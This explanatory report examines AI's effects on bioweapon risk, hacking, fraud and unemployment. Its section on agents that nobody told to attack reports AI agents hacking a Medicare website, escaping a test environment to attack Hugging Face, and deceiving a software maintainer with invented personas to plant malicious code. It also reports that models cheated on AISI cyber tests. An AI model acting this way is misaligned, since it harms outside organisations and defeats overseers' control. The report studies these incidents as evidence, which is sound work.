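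The experts also disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of the 77 put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. The medians are therefore useful mainly for comparing scenarios.

### Safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and several companies added further safeguards in 2025. Developers also use separate programs called classifiers to check conversations and block some of them, and they can ban users.

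Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a further step, selling the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research must apply. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra safety summary (September 2026) says that the model handles requests for help planning violent attacks more safely than its predecessor.

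Strict filters also block legitimate work, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask similar questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It kept blocking questions on subjects such as virology and toxicology, where ordinary research is closest to weapons work. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) adds that setting limits is hard when nobody knows how some AI systems will behave.

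According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that some of the scientists belonged to state-backed research groups. Anthropic blocked them.

These cases are evidence that trained scientists used chatbots for research that might have had peaceful aims, but not that a terrorist gained a weapon. They came to light only because Anthropic chose to look, and Gounder points out that no law required it to act.

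### Models that anyone can download

These safeguards don't stop someone who downloads a model and alters it. A developer can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, after publishing them.

Little testing of downloadable models has been made public. The Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for Meta, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, which have all released such models. Meta has said it tested novices with one of its models, but it published no figures.

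Participants in the laboratory trial used models without the usual biology filters, much as someone with an altered download would. The trial therefore indirectly suggests that a downloadable model as capable as the best ones of mid-2025 would probably give a beginner modest help at most. This finding becomes less reassuring as downloadable models improve, and it doesn't apply to experienced users.

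In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the drop in forecast risk from 1.25% to 0.4% also depends on safeguards that are not all in place today. They include a requirement that the most advanced models remain closed and a legal duty for companies that make genetic material to check their customers and orders. These checks would apply whichever model a customer had used, if any, but Gounder lists their absence among the gaps in current rules.

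## Has AI led to more hacking and online fraud?

AI makes parts of the work of criminals and government hackers faster and cheaper, but it is much less clear that it has increased hacking and fraud. Americans reported losing almost $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022, but losses were growing even faster before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2026 the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks, although experts had not yet seen one. Most Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI cyberattacks. The best evidence for that worry comes from tests of AI agents, whose hacking ability grew sharply in 2026.

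### Where AI helps an attacker

An attack on an organisation usually has several stages. The attacker chooses a target and gets in, either by deceiving someone who works there or by finding a flaw in its software. They then move from the first computer to more valuable ones, and steal data or lock files and demand money. A scammer who targets individuals can skip the break-in, because the victims hand over the money themselves.

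Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that protects the country's computer networks, judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that hackers were "almost certainly" using AI to support their existing methods, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The agency said they used it to study victims, deceive people, look for flaws and develop malicious software.

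A criminal choosing a target can ask a chatbot to summarise public information about a company or person. This saves time in attacks tailored to one victim, but a gang that sends the same message to a million people barely needs it.

AI helps more with deception. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, to 101 volunteers. About 54% clicked the link when an AI system had researched them and written the email. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary mass-produced ones. Each group had only about 25 people, so the percentages are rough. AI would mainly save a skilled criminal time, but it would help one who could otherwise send only generic messages to trick many more people.

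Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to scammers after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. Scammers impersonated bosses and relatives long before they could clone voices, so a scam that used AI might have worked without it.

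AI has helped hackers most with finding software flaws, at least in tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security risks, compares two OpenAI models on short hacking tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Success in simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%. But on tasks that involve avoiding detection, which an attacker moving through a real network also has to do, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

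AI probably helps criminals least with collecting the money. A chatbot can translate a ransom note or chat with many scam victims at once, but criminals still need accounts to receive the money and a way to hide where it went.

### What AI agents can do in tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI's hacking ability since 2023. It calculates time horizons for hacking tasks much as METR does for software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) uses an 80% success rate, stricter than METR's usual 50%. At that rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

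In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The growth over a year is

growth = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

which gives about 2.8 times a year for the older estimate and 5.9 times for the newer one. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more.

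The tests are now too easy to measure the strongest models. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) to compare models fairly. Without the limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. The figures are also imprecise because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. According to AISI's *Blog*, models have also cheated in all of its cyber tests, so completing a task doesn't always demonstrate the skill it was designed to test.

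AISI's longer tests come closer to a real attack. In one, called "The Last Ones", an agent must complete 32 steps across a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish another simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts.

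These agents attacked networks with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had already given them a way in. The results are good evidence that an agent can carry out a long attack without help, but not that it can defeat a well-run security team. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Many schools, hospitals and small firms are probably closer to AISI's undefended networks than to a hardened target.

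### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards against hacking, like those against weapons, can't stop someone who downloads a model and alters it. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as the best downloadable models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading downloadable models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On simulated networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Safeguards did little to stop the downloadable models AISI tested.

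In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. This estimate is within AISI's range and comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap widened over the summer.

The downloadable models are also cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for a full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" with either of two Claude models, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither downloadable model finished the simulation. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger Claude model until step 11 and then stalled.

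If downloadable models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, they would gain the hacking abilities that only closed models had in April 2026 by October or November. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its estimate whether downloadable models will repeat April's sudden jump. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that keeping these abilities away from criminals is no longer possible. He may be right in the long run, but organisations could repair many security flaws in six months.

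### Official warnings

In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In British intelligence reports, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%. Those two years are over, but it is hard to judge whether the forecast was right. The agency dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 a year earlier, a rise too large to be chance. But in a government survey, the share of British businesses reporting a breach or attack fell from 50% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Serious attacks may have become more common while everyday ones became rarer, but neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

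The agency's 2025 assessment extended the forecast to 2027 and judged AI "highly likely" (a probability of 80% to 90%) to increase the volume of attacks. In November 2026 it published a successor, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. Its annual review for the year to August 2026 is more specific about what AI will change. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but unlikely to change their goals.

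The warnings have become more urgent. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expected AI to help attackers exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale. He pointed to the number of flaws that software makers were repairing, including more than 1,000 in one month in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

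However, as Martin also notes, experts had not yet seen a rise in hackers exploiting flaws to match the surge in discoveries. The NCSC is a better judge than most because it has access to classified intelligence and doesn't sell AI. But it has an incentive to warn of attacks, because it is trying to persuade organisations to spend more on security and people would blame it more for missing a wave of attacks than for warning too early. Its statement that the rise has not yet come goes against that incentive, so it deserves particular weight.

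### What AI companies report

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state. They used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making decisions at four to six points in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

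If Anthropic's account is accurate, it shows that hackers have used AI for most of the steps in a real attack. It is weaker evidence that AI made them more capable, because skilled hackers already automated much of their work with ordinary software. Anthropic also published few technical details that outside researchers could use to check its account.

In reports that autumn, OpenAI also found that hackers mostly added AI to their old methods to work faster and did not gain new abilities from its models, while Google found malicious programs that queried a language model while running, though some were still experimental. These reports predate the April 2026 jump in AI ability, so they describe hackers with weaker tools than those available now.

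The companies benefit from some of these accounts. Anthropic's customers and investors may think its model is powerful if spies want to use it, and rivals have already accused the company of marketing through fear. OpenAI's finding that its models gave hackers no new abilities is convenient for OpenAI. But admitting that spies used a product can also embarrass its maker and lead to regulation.

The dispute over Mythos Preview is a good test of how far to trust AI companies' warnings about their own models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. That is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, but not that it was good at hacking. AISI,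 which sells neither model, found that both were well ahead of the earlier trend.

### Did attacks jump after ChatGPT?

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tried to measure the effect of AI directly, using two websites where people report abuse. On AbuseIPDB, they counted 464 million reports of malicious IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, between January 2022 and October 2023. On Chainabuse, they counted 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams between January 2021 and October 2023.

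Their method, interrupted time-series analysis, extends the trend from before an event and measures how far the real figures depart from it. Suppose a website gets 100 reports in week 0 and one more each week, so the trend predicts 150 in week 50 and 160 in week 60. If the event happens in week 50 and the site gets 180 reports that week and 200 in week 60, the jump is 30 and the weekly increase has risen from one to two.

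Luu and Samuel fitted this equation, with ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the event:

weekly reports = a + b × week + c × after + d × weeks since release

"After" is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, so c is the size of the jump. b is the trend before the release, and d is the change in that trend.

| | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly increase before ChatGPT (b) | 14,110 | 4.2 |
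| Jump at release (c) | 1,120,000 | 722 |
| Change in weekly increase (d) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

By these estimates, when ChatGPT came out, reports of malicious addresses jumped about 24% above the roughly 4.6 million a week expected from the earlier trend. For cryptocurrency scams, the jump was about 76% above the expected level of about 950 a week. Both jumps are statistically significant.

The later decline in malicious addresses, 16,670 reports a week, would add up over 47 weeks to about 783,000 reports, or 70% of the jump of 1.12 million. That would leave the total only about 6% above the old trend. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial because the weekly figure is tiny compared with the jump. The decline is not statistically significant, so the true figure could be quite different.

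The timing may be a coincidence. The data on malicious addresses begin on 1 January 2022 and the period before ChatGPT ends on 30 November, so it includes no December. If attacks usually rise around Christmas, the rise in December 2022 would look like an effect of ChatGPT. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also went bankrupt 19 days before ChatGPT's release, leaving many frightened customers for scammers to target. The jump in scam reports remained after Luu and Samuel allowed for the price of Bitcoin, but the price doesn't capture everything that changed after the bankruptcy.

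Reports can also rise without any more attacks. Companies can connect their security software to AbuseIPDB, so a few large new contributors could raise the total. Some of the reported activity is harmless, such as programs that copy web pages, and AI companies may have added to it by collecting a lot of text from the web. On the other site, scam reports could have grown as more victims heard of it. The scam figures also don't match, because the weekly numbers the equation produces add up to about 164,000 reports, not 281,115.

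ChatGPT also seems unlikely to have caused such a large jump so quickly. The first version wrote text and short pieces of code, and criminals would have needed time to learn to use it. Luu and Samuel could test whether ChatGPT was the cause by rerunning their analysis as if it had come out a few months earlier and checking for a jump at that date. They could also look for the same jump in a crime that chatbots can't help with. Without such checks, the study is weak evidence that AI increased cybercrime in 2023. Its data end long before AI agents could carry out a whole attack.

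### Fraud losses and data breaches

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has collected complaints from victims, mostly Americans, for more than 20 years.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 792,000 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | 847,000 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | 801,000 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | 880,000 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | 860,000 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
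| 2025 | 1,009,000 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so it had almost no effect on losses up to then. Whether losses have been unusually high since depends on how one extends the earlier trend. Losses rose by about $3 billion a year between 2020 and 2022, and at that pace they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025, slightly less than the real figure. In percentage terms they rose by about 57% a year, which would have taken them to about $40 billion. AI might have added a little to losses compared with the first projection, but actual losses were far below the second, which leaves no increase to attribute to AI.

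Neither method is reliable, because in 2020 and 2021 the pandemic moved much of life online and cryptocurrency prices soared, which helped scammers. Between 2022 and 2025, complaints rose by 26%, while the average loss rose by about 60%, from roughly $12,900 to $20,700. Scams may have become more convincing, but scammers may also have chosen richer victims or sold them bigger fake investments.

The FBI also counted about 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $900 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The true share involving AI is probably higher, since victims seldom know whether a chatbot wrote a message. But some of these complaints may be about scams that used AI only as bait, such as a fake investment in an AI company.

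Data breaches have also increased in Australia, where businesses and government agencies reported 893 in 2023 and 1,113 in 2024, according to the national audit office, ANAO. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this 25% rise. Australia's Privacy Commissioner expected the threat to continue, especially from malicious actors, but the figures do not separate out breaches that involved AI.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

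AI can help software companies find the same flaws it finds for hackers, and companies can search their code before they release it. They can also use the best closed models months before criminals get similar downloadable ones. The huge number of repairs worries the NCSC, but each repair also stops hackers from using that flaw against computers that have installed the update.

Security fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned the security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A fixed flaw therefore remains dangerous until users install the update, and AI has made that period riskier.

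So the balance depends largely on whether fixes reach people before criminals can exploit the flaws. A large technology company can install an update within hours, but a hospital may have old equipment whose maker no longer provides updates, and a small firm may have nobody responsible for installing them. The NCSC blames years of buying "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. ITPro says the likely result is a digital divide between organisations that keep up with AI-assisted crime and those that don't.

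Defenders may gain more than attackers in the long run, since they can fix most of the flaws in widely used software and keep checking new code. The transition is more dangerous, because decades of old flaws are becoming easy to find all at once. There was no visible surge in exploitation by November 2026, which is some evidence that defenders are coping so far, but the same would be true if criminals were a few months behind.

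Fraud differs from hacking because it exploits people's judgment, which can't be patched like software. Banks can delay unusual payments and people can call a relative back on a known number, but these precautions also inconvenience honest customers. AI can help banks spot suspicious payments, but a scammer only has to persuade one person for a few minutes. Attackers may therefore keep their advantage longest in fraud, even though it gets less attention than hacking.

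### Agents that nobody told to attack

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had asked it to hack anything. Its task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The internal agent lacked a public model's usual safeguards and had already tried and failed to get private data from another Australian health agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it took both public and non-public files from the Medicare site.

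OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything. The harm to patients seems to have been minor, but the response was slow. OpenAI had noted the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months after it happened and nine days after the email. Coker reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

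This break-in would almost certainly not have happened without the agent, because a person would not hack a government website to finish a report on medical spending. A human hacker might still have found the same flaw later, and the agent's discovery led the agency to start repairing it.

A month later, OpenAI said its models had got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?*. Soon afterwards, AISI had its own incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The agents had internet access, and the filters that normally block hacking were off. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in total. AISI found no resulting harm.

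Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single chain of events, so these figures are a poor basis for estimating how often agents do this. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

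AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor forbidden it. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible without breaking the rules, which may have pushed the agents to look for other ways to complete it. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and when it believed it was still in a simulation.

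In simulations reported on AISI's blog in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. The known real cases all come from companies and researchers who had weakened the models' safeguards, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour in ordinary use. But crime figures would be a poor way to detect such behaviour, since Services Australia did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI told it.

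Ordinary precautions worked against AISI's agent. The software project's maintainer reviewed the code, recognised it as malicious and rejected it, despite the pressure from fake personas.

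## Has AI raised unemployment so far?

AI has probably raised unemployment very little so far, if at all. The American rate was 4.0% in November 2026, only slightly higher than when ChatGPT came out, and it fell during the year in which AI agents improved fastest. There is better evidence that AI has made it harder for people in their early twenties to get a first job in programming and some kinds of office work, though high interest rates and the end of a hiring boom could explain part of the change.

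### Unemployment before and after ChatGPT

The table shows the unemployment rate in late 2022, a year ago and now. The 2022 figures are the ones statistical offices first published, and later revisions changed some of them slightly.

| | Late 2022 | Late 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.7% | 4.6% | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| United Kingdom | 3.7% | 5.0% | 4.6% (July to September 2026) |
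| European Union | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.2% (October 2026) |
| Euro area | 6.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% (October 2026) |

The latest American unemployment rate comes from *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), and the 2025 rate comes from *November Employment Report* (Calculated Risk, 2025). The rate fell by 0.6 percentage points between the two, about twice the change that chance would usually produce over twelve months.

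Late 2022 is an awkward starting point for measuring AI's effect on unemployment. The unemployment rate in the United States and Britain was then close to its lowest in about half a century, so some rise was likely even without AI.

Britain has had the largest increase, but an obvious alternative explanation is that the government raised employers' payroll tax in April 2025, which increased the cost of low-paid staff by the largest percentage. EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) also reports a warning from the Office for National Statistics that changes to its survey make short-term movements in the British figures less certain.

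Unemployment has risen in some European countries and fallen in others. According to Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026), it rose in Italy from 5.7% to 6.5% in the year to October and fell in Greece from 8.9% to 7.7%. In Denmark, where a larger share of companies use AI than anywhere else in the EU, it fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. Figures from a few countries aren't enough to show whether AI has raised unemployment, but if it had, Denmark would be a likely place to see it.

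Young Europeans did not bear an unusual share of the increase either. The number of unemployed people in the EU rose by 512,000 over the year, and people under 25 accounted for 111,000 of that increase, or 22%. They already made up about 22% of the unemployed.

### Low unemployment in a weak job market

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell. Rainey says the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. In a labour force of about 170 million, a drop from 4.6% to 4.0% means roughly a million fewer unemployed people. By that arithmetic, the number of people with jobs hardly changed, and nearly all of the improvement came from a smaller workforce.

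Some of the people who left the labor force may have given up looking for work, which is one way AI could harm workers without raising the unemployment rate. Retirement and lower immigration are at least as likely explanations. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, and that with almost no net immigration, this is fast enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising.

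Unemployment also depends on how quickly people lose jobs as well as how quickly they find them. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the rate settles at

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 24% of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at 1 / 25, or 4%. If hiring slows so that only 20% find work, the rate rises to about 4.8%. But if employers also lay off fewer people, 0.83% a month instead of 1%, the rate returns to 4%, even though the average job search now takes five months instead of just over four. Slower hiring hurts people without a job, including those leaving school or university.

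British employers seem to be doing this. The CBI (2026), an employers' organisation, calls the pattern "low hire, low fire" and says youth unemployment is above 16%. ActionForex's *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6%* (2026) reports that vacancies are at their lowest since 2014, apart from the pandemic.

AI is not necessarily the cause of the hard job market for young people, however. Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, reports that about a million young Britons are not in education, work or training. Many first jobs are in shops, pubs and hotels, which have lost 140,000 jobs in a year. Chatbots can't do physical work such as stacking shelves or serving drinks, so higher employment costs and weak spending are more likely causes of those losses.

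### How much people use AI at work

AI can only replace workers directly where employers use it, and many still don't. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, about a quarter of companies, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, say they have used AI in the previous two weeks, according to figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

Surveys of workers give higher figures, partly because someone can use a chatbot at a company that has no plans to adopt one. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

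These figures make it less likely that AI has already had a large effect on national unemployment. They don't rule out effects in the fields that use AI most, such as software. An employer can also stop hiring before it uses AI, because it expects AI to do the work next year.

### Measuring exposure

To look for AI's effect on unemployment, economists first need to know which jobs it could affect. They estimate each job's occupational exposure, which is the share of its tasks that AI could do or is already used for. They calculate this in two main ways.

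The older method starts with a US government database, O*NET, that lists the tasks in each occupation. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge each task. A task counted as fully exposed if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without making the work worse. It counted as half exposed if that would require extra software built on the model. The score for an occupation is

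exposure = share of fully exposed tasks + 0.5 × share of half-exposed tasks

If a job has ten equally important tasks, three of them fully exposed and four half exposed, its score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

The second method measures what people use AI for. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by task and matches the tasks to occupations. This avoids guessing, but it covers only one company's users, who are unusually likely to be programmers.

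Neither score measures whether AI will help a worker or replace them. If AI halves the time it takes to write a letter, an employer could cut half its letter writers or have each of them write twice as many letters. Graduates are more exposed than other workers because of the jobs they do. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that 63% of American graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, management, business or financial jobs, compared with 17% of people the same age without a degree.

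### Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs

Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how employment changed in jobs exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, then subtract the change in unexposed jobs, which they use as an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service workers (exposed) | 1,000 | 960 | −40 |
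| Care workers (unexposed) | 1,000 | 1,050 | +50 |

The number of customer service workers fell by 40. The method assumes that without AI it would have grown by 50, as care work did, so the estimated effect of AI is −40 − 50 = −90 jobs, or 9% of the customer service jobs in 2022.

That assumption, known as parallel trends, can easily be wrong. Suppose care work had already grown by 30 more jobs than customer service between 2019 and 2022. If it would have done so again without AI, the effect of AI is 60 jobs, not 90. So researchers check whether employment in the two groups was moving together before the event.

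The comparison is also misleading if AI affects the unexposed group. Suppose 30 people who couldn't get customer service jobs became care workers, raising the number of care workers to 1,080. The method would give an effect of −40 − 80 = −120 jobs. But without AI the town would have had 2,100 workers in total, and it has 2,040, so only 60 jobs are missing. The method's estimate is twice the real loss because it counts each person who moved once as a customer service job lost and again as a care job gained. A large relative decline in exposed jobs can therefore go with a much smaller rise in unemployment.

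### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, is the best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment. They used monthly records of the ages and jobs of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by exposure, using both kinds of score, and compared employment in the most and least exposed.

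In the November 2025 version of the paper, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in this way. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its late 2022 peak. Pay barely changed, so companies seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people rather than paying them less.

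Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not fall where people mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. This difference is harder to explain by a general slump in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down, which is most of what a new graduate offers, more easily than know-how gained through experience.

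The 16% is a relative figure, like the 9% in the invented town, and it doesn't mean that 16% of these young people are unemployed. ADP's records show who has a job at its client companies, but not whether someone who was never hired is working in a shop, studying for another degree or looking for work.

AI could seriously harm one generation of graduates without visibly changing the national unemployment rate. If 2.5 million Americans aged 22 to 25 would have been working in the most exposed occupations without AI, a 16% loss would be 400,000 people, or about 0.24% of the labour force. Even if all of them were looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by less than the 0.28 points needed to distinguish a change over a year from chance.

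A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compares graduates by what they studied. Among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, the share who initially had jobs fell by 5 percentage points. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because some took work in lower-paying sectors. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, describes the job market for computer science graduates as just as tough as during a major recession.

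Studies of earlier recessions have found that people who graduate into a bad job market earn less for about a decade. But those graduates recovered partly because the recession ended, and nobody knows whether companies will want as many junior programmers as they did before.

### The whole workforce

Researchers who look at all workers together have found much less. The Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations in the Current Population Survey, on the theory that a disruptive technology moves people between jobs. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues used a dissimilarity index:

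index = ½ × Σ |share of workers in an occupation now − share at the start|

The index is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of the workforce. If office workers fall from 50% to 45% of the workforce and care workers rise from 50% to 55%, the index is ½ × (5 + 5) = 5%, which means 5% of workers would have to change occupations to restore the old mix.

Gimbel and colleagues compared how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how it changed at the same stage of earlier technologies. The mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it had in the early years of the internet, and much of the change had begun before ChatGPT came out. They also found that unemployed people's previous jobs had not become more exposed to AI. That exposure should have risen if AI were putting people out of work.

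Their measure detects broad upheaval well but is poor at detecting a narrow one. If AI left 400,000 young people without jobs in a workforce of more than 160 million, the index could change by at most about a quarter of a point. The finding is therefore compatible with the one from Stanford.

The most detailed data come from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, such as software development, journalism and customer support, and linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. They could then compare chatbot users with non-users, before and after ChatGPT, instead of relying on a single score for each occupation.

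Most workers had tried chatbots, especially where employers encouraged it, but pay and hours did not change in any of the occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Users said chatbots saved them about 2.8% of their working time, or roughly one hour a week, which is too little for most employers to need fewer people.

The surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024, when chatbots mostly wrote replies, so the Danish result is weak evidence about the effects of agents that can finish a week's work. The surveys also covered only people who already had jobs in these occupations, so they would have missed anyone employers decided not to hire.

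Pay could fall without any loss of jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They found no detectable effect on employment, but after 2023 real wage growth declined by 6.7% in the occupations more exposed to AI. They estimate that 5.8 million workers together lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

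This result is less certain than the figures make it look. The effect was largest among the lowest-paid quarter of workers and among service workers, and absent among top earners, although well-paid office staff are the heaviest users of AI. A simpler explanation for slower pay growth among the lowest paid is that employers raised low wages unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, when they couldn't find staff, and those rises were bound to slow. The result also conflicts with the Stanford finding that companies changed the number of young workers they employed but not their pay.

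### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers projected the 2005–2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment forward to the present. The trend gives about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million.

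About half of the gap comes from a fall of 700,000 in white-collar employment since April 2023, and the other half is growth that didn't happen. Over the same period the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, which helps explain why unemployment stayed low. The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

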